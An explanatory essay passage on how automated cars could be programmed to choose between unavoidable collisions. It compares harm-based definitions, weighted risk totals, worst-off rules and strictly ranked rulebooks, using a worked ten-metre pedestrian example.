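Beckers and colleagues' main example is close to the ten-metre one. An automated car carrying a driver called Bob is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car, but the system allows a driver ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence, which injures Bob less badly than the collision would have. They score Bob's wellbeing at 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the stationary car.

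If the default is being unhurt, the car harmed Bob by 0.5, even though he would have been worse off if it had driven straight on. Their definition of causation allows this by holding some of the actual facts fixed. Bob's car did not hit the stationary car. If we keep that fixed and take away the swerve, Bob is unhurt, so the swerve caused his injury. They need to hold facts fixed for cases like one in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack surely harmed him, even though he would have died anyway.

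Beckers and colleagues then add a stricter test, under which an action "strictly" harms someone only if the alternative would have turned out at least as well for them. Driving straight on would have been worse for Bob, so the car harmed him but did not strictly harm him, and its manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes that option and Bob is right that he could have avoided the obstacle, the car did strictly harm him. The definition makes clear what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about, but it does not settle who is right.

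It settles even less in the ten-metre example. Bob suffered a smaller injury in place of a larger one, but each of the car's options injures someone whom another option would have spared. If the default is being unhurt, an injured pedestrian can claim strict harm after the car brakes, and so can an injured passenger after it swerves. A designer could make the pedestrian's injury count for less by setting a lower default, arguing that people who step in front of cars cannot expect to escape unhurt, but that is a judgement about fault.

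Beckers and colleagues apply their definition to the surgeon who could kill one healthy visitor to save five patients. They set the default at everyone's current state of health and conclude that taking the organs harms the visitor, while leaving the visitor alone harms nobody. That conclusion holds only if the patients' "current state of health" includes the fact that they are dying. If the default is staying alive, leaving the visitor alone harms five people, because the definition allows inaction to be a cause. The answer again depends on the default, which someone has to defend on other grounds.

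### Scoring broken rules

Designers can also measure how badly the car breaks its rules instead of estimating injuries. Each rule gets a violation score, which is zero if the car complies and grows as the breach gets worse. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for 19 driving rules, from avoiding pedestrians to keeping passengers comfortable. For a collision with a pedestrian, the score is the kinetic energy the car loses plus the energy the pedestrian gains, about 8 kilojoules in the ten-metre example. For speeding, it is the square of the excess over the limit.

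Small decisions in these formulas can change which car scores better. By default, the score for getting too close to other vehicles uses the worst moment of the trip. Adding up every moment instead would favour a car that came very close once over one that stayed slightly too close for a long time.

Kilojoules and squared speeds have no common unit, so Chang and colleagues combine the rules by their priority, using a structure called a rulebook. In their "error value", a broken rule adds $2^m$ points, where $m$ is the number of rules that rank below it. For four rules in a strict order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Breaking the top rule costs 8, and breaking all three of the others costs only 7. The same holds for a list of any length, because

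$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{m-1} = 2^m - 1$$

which is always one less than $2^m$. No number of breaches lower down can outweigh a breach higher up, so the error value reproduces strict priority, in which no gain on a lower rule can justify any loss on a higher one. It does this with an ordinary sum.

But the error value only records whether the car broke each rule. Suppose a designer ranks four of the rules in this order: do not hit pedestrians, do not hit vehicles, stay on the drivable part of the road, and keep to the correct side. In the ten-metre example, braking scores 8. Swerving left hits a vehicle on the wrong side of the road and scores 5. Swerving right leaves the road and scores 2, the lowest of the three, so the car swerves right. It would do the same even if it could brake to walking pace before touching the pedestrian. The score also leaves out the passenger's injury, because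 none of the 19 rules is about hitting a wall.

A shorter list gives a worse result. Suppose the only rules are "do not hit anyone" and, below it, "do not brake harshly". The car has no room to swerve and will hit a pedestrian whether or not it brakes. Braking breaks both rules, for 3 points, while carrying on at 50 km/h breaks only the first, for 2. Hitting the pedestrian without braking therefore has the lower error value and ranks as the better choice. The full list of 19 includes a rule requiring the car to slow down for nearby pedestrians, which would prevent this mistake. A designer could also compare the violation scores themselves, so that a slower impact counts as a smaller breach of the top rule.

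Chang and colleagues tested whether their ranked rules matched human judgement, using a dataset in which people had compared possible paths for a car in 92 traffic scenarios. The rules picked the path that people preferred 80.9 per cent of the time. A random forest, a statistical model trained on people's choices, did so 82.3 per cent of the time. Neither could have done much better, since the typical annotator agreed with the group's overall preference only about 84 per cent of the time.

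That is a good result for rules that nobody had fitted to the data. When the researchers let an algorithm reorder the groups of rules separately for each scenario, the match rose to about 86 per cent, though some improvement was inevitable because the algorithm chose each order to fit people's choices. In one case, several pedestrians walked up close to the car, and the standard order favoured swerving to give them more room. Most people wanted the car to hold its course, and the researchers suggest they did so because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The pedestrian in the ten-metre example also caused the problem, but none of the violation scores takes that into account. Still, agreement about which path looks like better driving is weak evidence about whom a car should injure.

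Chang and colleagues also tested two simple driving agents in a simulator, using 200 ordinary scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on Californian collision reports. One agent followed a set path using fixed control rules, and the other had learned to drive by trial and error. An error value of 1 means the agent broke every rule.

| Scenarios | Path-follower: runs with a broken rule | Path-follower: average error value | Trained agent: runs with a broken rule | Trained agent: average error value |
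|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, vehicles only | 76.6% | 0.127 | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Ordinary, with a pedestrian | 86.4% | 0.124 | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 0.470 | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 0.265 | 92.7% | 0.105 |

An agent can easily break at least one rule when the list covers matters such as staying in the centre of the lane, so the percentages are less alarming than they look. The average error values are more useful because they give most of the weight to the top rules. The trained agent did slightly worse than the path-follower in ordinary traffic but much better in near-accidents. A simple count of broken rules would have hidden much of that difference. Neither agent is comparable to a commercial robotaxi, so the results test the scoring method more than they test self-driving cars.

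### The smallest total or the smallest worst risk

Even if everyone agreed on how to measure one person's loss, the car would still have to combine the losses of several people. The invented risks from earlier give different answers depending on how it does this:

| Action | Risk of serious injury | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Pedestrian 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
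| Swerve left | Passenger 0.14, other occupant 0.14 | 0.28 | **0.14** |
| Swerve right | Passenger 0.20 | **0.20** | 0.20 |

Swerving right, into the wall, gives the lowest total risk, but swerving left, into the oncoming car, keeps the highest risk to any one person lowest. Over 100 such crashes, swerving left would seriously injure about 28 people and swerving right about 20. A designer who prefers left therefore accepts about eight more serious injuries so that nobody faces a risk above 0.14.

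The philosopher Derek Leben proposed a rule of the second kind, based on the work of John Rawls. Rawls argued that people who did not know which position in society they would occupy would choose principles that make the worst position as good as possible. In Leben's version, as described by Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020) in *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles*, the software estimates each person's probability of survival under each manoeuvre and picks the manoeuvre whose lowest probability is highest. If several tie, it repeats the comparison, and if they still tie, it chooses at random. If we use the chance of escaping serious injury instead of the chance of survival, the lowest figures are 0.70 for braking, 0.86 for swerving left and 0.80 for swerving right, so the car swerves left.

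The philosopher Geoff Keeling objected that Leben's rule gives too much weight to whoever is worst off. If the oncoming vehicle were a minibus and ten people in all faced a risk of 0.14, swerving left would injure 1.4 people on average, seven times as many as swerving right. Under the rule, the car would still swerve left, because the highest individual risk from doing so would still be 0.14. A defender can correctly reply that no single person in the minibus has as strong a complaint as the passenger facing 0.20, but it is hard to see why ten complaints should count for no more than one.

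Rawls's thought experiment may not support Leben's rule either. Suppose you know that you will be one of the three people in the original example, but not which one. Your chance of serious injury is 10 per cent if the car brakes, about 9.3 per cent if it swerves left and about 6.7 per cent if it swerves right. If you only want to avoid injury, you should want the car to swerve right. The economist John Harsanyi made this sort of argument against Rawls. Leben could answer that people would be especially cautious when their lives were at stake, but they are more likely to be injured if the car swerves left than if it swerves right.

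The total seems the better measure when the injuries are alike and the risks are this close. Looking at the worst-off person is more plausible when one option would make someone's death almost certain. People seem to mind concentrated risk. Beckers and colleagues report that a policy that is certain to harm one person troubles people more than one that gives each of *n* people a 1-in-*n* chance of the same harm. They suggest adding up everyone's harm, then adding a penalty if some group (which may be a single person) suffers much more than average. This would not help in the ten-metre example if every option singles out one or two people, because all three options would then get the same penalty and the total would decide again. Some of the driving software discussed later combines totals with worst-off measures.

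### Objections to using the numbers

A car that minimises expected injury will sometimes hit people because they have taken precautions. In the best-known example, from Goodall, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. It will hit the one with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Given a choice between two cars, it will hit the one with the better safety rating. Goodall thinks many people would find this unfair, because the people who paid for protection become the targets. Minimising the highest risk to any one person, instead of the total, does not solve the problem. If a rider's risk when hit is 0.2 with a helmet and 0.4 without, hitting the helmeted rider minimises both the total and the highest risk.

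Riders are unlikely to stop wearing helmets in response, since a helmet is useful in every crash and such choices must be very rare. The unfairness is harder to dismiss. A designer can remove it by having the software ignore helmets and treat both riders as facing a risk of 0.3. The car then has no basis for choosing between them, and if it chooses at random it will seriously injure an average of three people in every ten such crashes instead of two. That additional injury may be acceptable for the sake of a rule that does not single out careful people.

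The same objection applies to the ten-metre example. The passenger's risk in a crash with the wall is only 0.20 partly because the passenger is belted into a modern car. Goodall also recommends that cars protect vulnerable road users "foremost", which generally means directing danger towards people with more protection. Holding both views is difficult without saying which kinds of protection count. Pedestrians cannot wear airbags, so there is a case for treating them differently from a rider who left a helmet at home.

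A more practical objection is that the car cannot estimate risks this precisely. The pedestrian's risk of 0.30 is about what Monfort and Mueller's formula gives for a 63-year-old at 32 km/h. For an average adult, the formula gives 0.19, in which case braking has the smallest total and the car should not swerve. The answer changes when the pedestrian's age passes the mid-forties, so the car would have to guess in a fraction of a second whether a stranger was 40 or 50.

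The formula is also uncertain. Across Monfort and Mueller's 95 per cent interval for the effect of age, the 63-year-old's risk ranges from about 0.23 to 0.44, even if the rest of the formula is exactly right. The formula does not cover children under 16, the pedestrians a car is most likely to meet near a school. And American pedestrians face the same risk as German ones at speeds 20 to 40 per cent lower, apparently because American vehicles are taller, so a car designed for one country could misjudge the risk in the other.

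This is a good argument against acting on small differences, but not against measuring harm at all. Braking reduces the average pedestrian's risk of serious injury from about 55 to 19 per cent, and no plausible error about age would reverse that. Goodall suggests starting with similarly coarse rules: injury is better than death, and property damage is better than injury. A designer could let the car leave its lane only if doing so looked much safer than braking. If leaving the lane had to cut the total risk by, say, more than half, the car in the ten-metre example would brake, because 0.20 is more than half of 0.30. But this threshold would favour the passenger over the pedestrian in close cases.

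### Losses that may not add up

Adding up losses also assumes that they belong on one scale. Beckers and colleagues discuss a puzzle by the philosopher Alastair Norcross about three events:

- A: one person dies prematurely.
- B: five million people have moderate headaches.
- C: five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death.

Norcross claims that most people think A is worse than B, however many headaches there are. They also think B is worse than C, since people will drive to a pharmacy for headache pills despite a small risk of dying on the way. But C is expected to cause about five deaths, so it seems worse than A. If all three judgements are right, the ranking is circular and no set of numbers can represent it.

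Beckers and colleagues reply that people are judging two different versions of C, because they ignore the risk of driving, which is familiar, but exaggerate the same risk when it comes from a leak of poisonous gas. If the software weights probabilities in the same way, the circle disappears. Similarly, Beckers and colleagues explain that people treat a risk of one in a million as zero, and so want driverless cars to travel at the speed limit even after learning that, in the example given, driving at 80 per cent of it would halve fatal accidents.

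This may describe people accurately, but it is a strange way to program a car, because a death in a familiar kind of crash is as great a loss as a death from poisonous gas. Beckers and colleagues accept that policymakers will have to weigh how people judge risks against how they should judge them. It may also be reasonable to accept more risk from driving, because people value being able to go where they like.

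The other defence of a common scale is that people trade these things off anyway. A city that raises a speed limit exchanges some safety for shorter journeys, whether or not anyone calculates the price. A stated figure such as $14.2 million at least lets people argue about the exchange. But choosing between two losses does not prove that they already had a common measure. Someone who refuses to trade any number of headaches for a death can still choose consistently by putting death first and considering headaches only to break ties. Applying that refusal to tiny risks of death requires giving up a great deal, because almost everything a car does carries such a risk.

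### What the victim is still owed

Suppose that swerving right was the best choice but broke the passenger's leg. Philosophers call whatever is still owed or regretted after a justified choice a "moral remainder". If the duty to the passenger still holds, as Bernard Williams would say, the passenger might deserve an apology, an explanation and payment of medical bills, even if nobody should have programmed the car differently.

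This regret differs from regret about bad luck, such as a lightning strike, because a company wrote the rule under which its car drove a healthy person into a wall for a stranger's benefit. That is a good reason for the company, or the people who gain from such rules, to compensate that person. Millan Blanquel and colleagues mention proposals for owners of automated vehicles to contribute to a common fund for victims, through insurance or a tax. Such a fund would also pay a pedestrian whom the car hit while braking.

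A single total does not show who has a claim. Once the software has chosen the option with a total of 0.20 over those with 0.28 and 0.30, the passenger's injury is just part of the best available result. Beckers and colleagues' distinction between harm and strict harm is better here, because it lets a manufacturer say that it was right to steer Bob into the fence and still admit that this harmed him. To apply the distinction after a crash, investigators would need to know which options the car rejected and how much risk it estimated for each person. If the car stores only the total for the option it chose, nobody can tell the passenger how much danger the pedestrian was in.

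## Ranking the rules

To add up losses, a designer has to decide how much risk to a passenger is worth taking to protect a pedestrian. Many engineers would rather not make that decision, so they rank the rules by importance, as Asimov did. The car then satisfies the most important rule as far as it can before applying the next one.

### Strict priority

Number the rules from the most important to the least, and let $r_i(x)$ be the violation score of action $x$ on rule $i$. Under strict priority, the car prefers $x$ to $y$ if there is some rule $k$ for which

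$$r_k(x) < r_k(y) \quad\text{and}\quad r_i(x) = r_i(y)\ \text{ for every } i < k$$

The car compares the two actions on the top rule and goes down a level only if they tie. Dictionaries order words in the same way, which is why this is also called lexicographic order. "Azure" comes before "bad" because a comes before b, and the z makes no difference.

Suppose a car has three ranked rules: do not hit anyone, stay in lane, and do not brake harshly. A cyclist falls over some way ahead, and the next lane is empty. Carrying on would break the first rule, so the car rejects that option. Changing lanes and braking hard both satisfy the first rule, so the car compares them on the second rule, which changing lanes would break. The car therefore brakes hard, even though this breaks the third rule, and however unpleasant it is for the passenger.

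In ordinary driving, most of the paths the planner considers avoid a collision. These paths tie at zero on the top rules, so the lower rules usually determine which one it chooses. When a collision is unavoidable, the top rules alone usually determine the choice.

A complete ranking of a finite list of actions always has at least one best action. A car with ranked rules therefore has an instruction to follow even when every action breaks a rule. Asimov's First Law could not provide one in the ten-metre example.

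### Collisions instead of harm

The engineers Chris Gerdes and Sarah Thornton rewrote Asimov's laws as a ranking that a car could apply:

1. Do not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. Do not collide with another vehicle, unless the only way to avoid it breaks the first law.
3. Do not collide with anything else, unless the only way to avoid it breaks one of the first two laws.

Gerdes and Thornton replaced "harm" with "collision" because a car that must prevent harm needs some concept of harm and of which actions cause it. In the film *I, Robot*, a robot calculates two people's chances of survival to several significant figures before deciding whom to save, and they did not expect cars to do anything similar soon. A car is most likely to injure someone by hitting them, so avoiding collisions prevents most of the harm it could do. To apply the laws, the car only has to sort objects into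 three categories.

The new wording also narrows the car's responsibilities. Asimov's robots may not stand by while someone comes to harm, so a car that followed his rule literally might have to drive into an accident that had nothing to do with it. Under the new laws, the car only has to avoid hitting things itself, so it isn't responsible for preventing other injuries, such as a hand shut in its door.

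Gerdes and Thornton admitted that their laws would sometimes produce a worse result than a calculation of harm would. A minor injury to a pedestrian might do society less harm than serious damage to property, but the laws would still put the pedestrian first. Gerdes and Thornton thought people might accept this for the sake of clarity, since truly unavoidable collisions should be very rare.

Gerdes and Thornton also considered a fourth law, requiring cars to obey traffic rules, but were less sure that it belonged in a ranking. They thought automated cars might do better to weigh traffic rules against other goals, since drivers routinely cross a solid line to get past a double-parked car.

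None of the laws mentions the passenger. This omission usually matters little, because a car that avoids hitting things also protects the people inside it, but it matters a great deal when the car has to choose what to hit.

### Rulebooks

A list of three laws is too short for everyday driving. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a more general structure, the rulebook, which they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority order. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more. An outcome is the whole scene as it unfolds, including the paths of all other road users.

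The order does not have to be complete. One rule can outrank another, two rules can have equal rank, or the rulebook can leave them unranked against each other. An outcome $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a rule } r' \text{ above } r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

So an outcome may be worse on one rule only if it is better on a more important one. When the rules are ranked in a single order with no ties, this definition is the same as strict priority.

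Equal rank and no rank are easy to confuse. If two rules have equal rank, designers may merge them into one score, such as a weighted sum, so a gain on one can offset a loss on the other. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats ordinary weighing as the special case in which all rules have equal rank. Speedy's makers in effect gave the Second and Third Laws equal rank.

If two rules are unranked, the rulebook doesn't determine which should give way when they conflict. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that comes up behind an obstacle and can stop, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary and pass with plenty of room. Their rulebook puts "do not get stuck" at the top and leaves "stay in lane" and "keep clear of obstacles" unranked below it. It therefore ranks both ways of passing above stopping, but doesn't rank either above the other. Censi and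 colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a regulator can settle what matters and leave the rest to manufacturers. The car still has to pass one way or the other, so developers must fill in the missing priorities before it drives.

A rulebook can also guide a robot when every possible outcome is terrible, because it ranks outcomes from better to worse and discards none of them. Censi and colleagues write that a robot must "keep calm and choose the least catastrophic option". Many planners instead treat a rule as a limit and discard any path that crosses it. If every path crosses a limit, the planner has no path left to choose, as happened when the robot constitution vetoed all three actions in the ten-metre example.

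This only works well if the scores distinguish bad breaches from worse ones. Suppose a rule gives a score of 1 to any trip on which the car exceeds 45 km/h. If the car has to speed up briefly to avoid a crash, that rule then gives it no reason to slow down again. Censi and colleagues would instead count the time the car spends above the limit, possibly multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone will at least brake.

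They also proved that designers can rank two unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank, or add a new rule below all the others, all without reversing any preference already in the rulebook. A country could use these changes to adapt an international rulebook to its own roads.

A new rule near the top has no such guarantee. Suppose a designer notices that Gerdes and Thornton's laws omit the passenger, and adds "do not injure the passenger" in second place, scored by the risk of serious injury. In the ten-metre example, the original laws send the car into the wall. The passenger's risk, using invented figures, is 0.20 at the wall and 0.14 in a collision with the oncoming car, so the new rule makes it hit the oncoming car instead and endangers the other driver.

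### One crash, two rulebooks

Censi and colleagues tested their method on an unavoidable collision, using the software of a modified Renault Zoe. They made the planner believe that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving towards it at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h), and the researchers limited its braking to 3.5 m/s². Even without any reaction time, it needed

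$$\frac{9.5^2}{2 \times 3.5} \approx 12.9 \text{ m}$$

to stop. That is already too far, and the other vehicles would come 2.7 metres closer while it braked. By the same arithmetic, the car would hit the vehicle in its own lane at about 4 m/s, or 15 km/h.

One version of the rulebook treated all collisions alike and scored them by the car's expected speed on impact. The car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the swerve gave it a longer path to slow down and made the impact gentler. In the other version, avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority over avoiding those that someone else had caused. The vehicle in the car's own lane was driving against the traffic, so hitting it was not the car's fault. The car therefore stayed in its lane and hit that vehicle at a higher speed.

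The experiment shows that changing one priority can change what the car hits, and that people can predict the change by reading the rulebook. It is less informative about real emergencies. The collision was unavoidable only because the researchers had limited the car's braking. With the 8 m/s² used in the ten-metre example, the car could have stopped in under six metres and hit nobody. The experiment also didn't test the harder choice between a vehicle and a pedestrian, since both obstacles were vehicles.

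NuTonomy's working rulebooks had about 15 rules, for cars that drove only in limited areas. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs, far too many for people to rank. Censi and colleagues proposed sorting the rules into about a dozen groups and ranking the groups, which leaves only 66 pairs. They thought human safety obviously belonged at the top, but that no other group had an obvious place.

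Researchers still use rulebooks, often for more modest purposes than choosing between crashes. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) ranks three rules for German motorways, in order of priority: keeping a safe distance, obeying no-overtaking signs, and not driving faster than traffic on the left. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the method to outcomes the car cannot predict with certainty.

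### Comparing a ranking with human judgement

Chang and colleagues tested 15 of their 19 rules using Reasonable Crowd, a dataset of human preferences from an earlier study of rulebooks. Sixty-five people, who each reported more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, watched pairs of simulated videos. Each pair showed a car handling the same traffic in two ways, and the viewers picked the more reasonable driving. They made about 40,000 judgements on 1,682 pairs.

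Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing these data. It ranked neither option higher in 118 of the pairs, about 7 per cent, mostly because the experts had not ranked the rules about keeping clear of vehicles on the left and on the right. The researchers settled those pairs with a small decision tree trained on people's choices. Together, the rulebook and the tree matched the crowd 78.4 per cent of the time. This was about as often as logistic regression, which matched the crowd 79.1 per cent of the time by adding up the violation scores, using weights fitted to the same choices.

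The average hides a large difference between easy and hard cases. The rulebook and tree agreed with viewers 87 per cent of the time when viewers were nearly unanimous, but only 57 per cent of the time, little better than chance, when they were almost evenly split. No ranking could closely match viewers who disagree with each other, so this is not really a fault in the ranking. But it does mean that most of the success came from cases in which people hardly needed a rule.

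In one pair, the car hit either a vehicle or a pedestrian, and 29 of 34 viewers preferred the collision with the vehicle. The rulebook gave the same result because its top rule was to avoid pedestrians. Logistic regression and the random forest both selected the collision with the pedestrian, even though about 14 per cent of all the pairs involved collisions. A designer can prevent that mistake by putting pedestrians at the top of the rulebook, but a trained model may make it without anyone noticing.

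In the other pair, one car strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road, and the other stayed on its own side but passed much too close to a vehicle on its right. All 14 viewers preferred the first car. The second ranked higher under the rulebook, which put staying on the correct side above keeping clear of other vehicles. Because the priority was strict, it made no difference that the first car's breach was minor and the second's was serious. The researchers suggested ignoring breaches of a higher rule that fall below some threshold.

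The study is limited as evidence about crashes. It covered sunny weather on two simple maps, the other road users never reacted to the car, and it was sometimes unclear from the videos whether the car had hit anything. Chang and colleagues got a closer match by reordering groups of rules for each scenario, but they always kept the rules about immediate safety at the top. Their result supports flexibility about the lower priorities but provides little evidence about how to rank one collision against another.

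### Three orders for the ten-metre example

Gerdes later helped write a very different ranking. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) puts the duty of care to all road users first, actively avoiding harm second and obeying the traffic code third. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to hurt others. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car may cross a solid line to avoid a pedestrian, because avoiding harm outranks the traffic code. American courts already accept necessity as a defence in some such cases. If the oncoming lane is occupied, the car must stay out of it, because swerving would breach its duty to someone driving properly.

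In Stanford HAI's interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes said that when someone creates a conflict, the car should resolve it with that person, without involving anyone else. The car still owes that person a duty of care, so it must do everything physically possible to avoid hitting them. But it does not compare their likely injuries with other people's. Gerdes thought nobody could make that comparison reliably in a crash anyway, because too much depends on how other people react and on the details of the impact.

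A third possible order puts the car's passenger first. Gerdes and Thornton pointed out that carmakers have mostly designed for the safety of occupants, but doubted that the public would accept a car that gave little weight to pedestrians' safety. The table shows the results of all three orders in the ten-metre example, using the invented risks from earlier and assuming that the car was driving properly when the pedestrian stepped out.

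| Order | Brake in lane | Swerve left | Swerve right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision type first | Hits a pedestrian: breaks the top rule | Hits a vehicle: breaks the second rule | Hits a wall: breaks the third rule | **Swerve right** |
| Fault first | Pedestrian caused the collision | Car is at fault | Car is at fault | **Brake in lane** |
| Own passenger first | Passenger's risk 0 | Passenger's risk 0.14 | Passenger's risk 0.20 | **Brake in lane** |

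Gerdes's earlier ranking sends the car into the wall, and the later one keeps it in its lane. Both are clear and come from people who have thought hard about the problem. Once the rules are ranked, strict priority determines what the car does, but it doesn't help designers choose the ranking.

Putting fault first and putting the passenger first lead to the same action here, but for unrelated reasons. If the obstacle were a lorry instead of a pedestrian, braking in lane would endanger the passenger as well. A car that put fault first would still brake and hit the lorry, while one that put its passenger first might swerve into the oncoming car if that impact seemed likely to be less severe.

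Under the fault-first order, the choice between the pedestrian and the passenger also depends on whether the car was driving at a reasonable speed before the emergency. If 50 km/h was too fast for a street with parked cars and children, a court might well hold the car partly responsible for hitting the pedestrian. All three actions would then involve fault, so they would tie on a pass-or-fail rule. If the next rule minimised the total risk of serious injury, the car would swerve right, because that action has the lowest total, 0.20.

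There is a good case for not steering danger towards people who have done nothing wrong, since drivers who keep to their own side of the road can reasonably expect that no car will be programmed to hit them. But fault is a poor guide to how much injury someone deserves. The person who runs into the road is often a child, and an adult who steps out carelessly has made a mistake most people sometimes make. The fault-first order seems most convincing when the possible injuries are similar, and much less convincing when staying in lane would probably kill someone and swerving would only bruise another person.

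### When a small breach outranks a large one

Ranking two rules without setting a trade-off between them gives the higher one infinite weight, so the car may cause a severe harm to avoid a slight one. Suppose the car in the ten-metre example could either brake and hit the pedestrian at walking pace, or swerve right and hit the wall hard enough to put the passenger's life at risk. Under Gerdes and Thornton's laws, it would swerve, because no danger to the passenger can justify a collision with a pedestrian. A car that ranked fault first would hit a child who ran into the road rather than leave its lane and clip an oncoming car's wing mirror, and a car that put its passenger first would kill a pedestrian to save the passenger from a bruise.

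This insensitivity is the strongest objection to strict priority, and it applies to any order in which the lower rules protect something important. The objection is much weaker when the lower rules concern comfort or lane markings, because hardly anyone thinks that some amount of smooth braking would justify hitting a cyclist. But it is very hard to defend an order in which preventing one person's injuries outweighs preventing any amount of injury to someone else.

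Counting small differences as ties looks like an easy remedy, but it can make the ranking circular. Suppose the top rule is to hit the pedestrian as slowly as possible, the second is to protect the passenger, and the car treats impact speeds less than 3 km/h apart as equal. It has three manoeuvres to choose from:

| Manoeuvre | Speed on hitting the pedestrian | Passenger's risk of serious injury |
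|---|---|---|
| A | 10 km/h | 0.30 |
| B | 12 km/h | 0.20 |
| C | 14 km/h | 0.10 |

A and B tie on speed, so B wins because it is safer for the passenger. B and C also tie on speed, and C wins for the same reason. But A and C differ by 4 km/h, so A beats C on the top rule. Each manoeuvre loses to another, so the car has no best choice.

Fixed bands avoid the circle. If the car treats all speeds from 10 up to 13 km/h as equal, and does the same for speeds from 13 up to 16 km/h, then A and B tie, C falls into the worse band, and the car picks B. But the edges of the bands are arbitrary. B and C differ by 2 km/h, as A and B do, yet the car ignores the difference between A and B and treats the one between B and C as decisive. Narrower bands make the edges less troubling but bring back the original insensitivity.

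### Ties, numbers and scores

Even a complete order of rules can rank victims equally. If the car must hit one of two pedestrians at the same speed, a rule about pedestrians does not distinguish between them, and the car must choose by the lower rules. One pedestrian might die because the car would have to cross a lane marking to hit the other. If the options also tie on every lower rule, the car is in the same position as the Bristol robot that dithered between two people in danger.

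Measured scores break most ties, but not always sensibly. If hitting one pedestrian transfers 8.0 kilojoules and hitting the other transfers 8.1, the car has a clear instruction, but it is based on a difference smaller than the car's measurement error, and the next update might reverse it.

A ranking also needs some way to count victims. Gerdes and Thornton's second law treats a collision with a minibus carrying ten people like a collision with a car carrying one, and avoiding a single pedestrian takes priority over avoiding either. Within one level of the ranking, whether the number of victims matters depends on the scoring formula. Hitting three pedestrians is worse than hitting one if the score adds up the energy of every impact, but may be no worse if it records only the worst impact.

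*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) compares paths by their worst breach among rules of equal rank. Suppose one path breaks both the lane rule and the speed rule by 0.35, and another breaks only the lane rule, by 0.40. The method favours the first path because its worst breach is smaller, whereas adding up the breaches would favour the second. The method also treats two paths as equally good if their worst breaches at the highest level are equal, regardless of any breaches of lower-ranked rules. In a crash, it could therefore ignore an additional injury to the passenger.

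Chang and colleagues measured how much such details matter. Their rule about the correct side of the road normally counts any part of the car that crosses over. When they counted only the position of the car's centre, the rulebook's preference changed in 69 pairs from the Reasonable Crowd dataset, and a different rule became decisive in 171. The order of the rules stayed the same, so people who approve a ranking without looking at the formulas may be leaving more undecided than they think.

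### Why engineers still rank

Defenders of ranking can accept most of this and still prefer ranking to a calculation of total harm, because an order is easy to explain. If a car hits a vehicle to avoid a pedestrian, its maker can point to the rule that decided the choice, and anyone who disagrees knows which priority to dispute. With a weighted sum of 14 scores, even the designers may struggle to say which weight was responsible. A short list of rules has this advantage, but the list becomes harder to explain as the number of rules approaches 200 and more scoring formulas are added.

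Ranking the rules also lets investigators check a car's behaviour afterwards. Xiao and colleagues designed a test that searches for a higher-ranked path than the one the car took, among those it could have driven. If the search finds one, the car fails. A car can pass despite hitting someone if every alternative was worse under the rules. Xiao and colleagues recognised that the test might be too strict, since it would fail a car for missing even a slightly better path, and they suggested adding a "provisional pass" that would lead to further investigation. The test can't show whether the ranking itself is good.

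The third defence is that ranking requires less information from the car's sensors. To apply Gerdes and Thornton's laws, the car needs to distinguish pedestrians and cyclists from vehicles and other objects, but it does not need to know that the pedestrian is 63, which was enough to change the answer when the car added up risks of injury. This is a considerable advantage in the 0.84 seconds before impact, but it depends on the order of the rules. A car that puts fault first has to work out who had the right of way and whether its own speed was reasonable, and one that puts its passenger first may have to predict how badly each crash would hurt the passenger.

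## Turning priorities into software

With only three actions to compare, a person can apply a ranked list by reading down it. A car's planner has to choose from a continuous range of braking and steering commands, and it may have to choose again ten times a second. Many planners treat this as an optimisation problem: among all the paths the car could physically drive, they look for the one with the lowest cost. Gerdes and Thornton describe a simple cost for keeping to a lane:

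$$J = C_1 \sum_i e_i^2 + C_2 \sum_i (\Delta\delta_i)^2$$

Here $e_i$ is the car's distance from its intended path at moment $i$, $\Delta\delta_i$ is the change in steering angle, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are weights. A larger $C_2$ makes the steering gentler but lets the car drift further from the path. Engineers can add a rule such as "do not hit a pedestrian" either as a limit on the paths the car can take or as another term in the cost function.

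### Limits the planner may not cross

A hard constraint is a limit that the planner may never cross. If avoiding pedestrians is a hard constraint, the planner discards every path that would hit a pedestrian, however smooth or quick it is, so nobody has to decide how to weigh comfort against a collision.

This works only while some path satisfies every constraint. If the laws against hitting pedestrians, vehicles and other objects are all hard constraints, the ten-metre example has no solution, and the software returns an error instead of a path. Ranking the laws beforehand makes no difference, because hard constraints have no order of priority.

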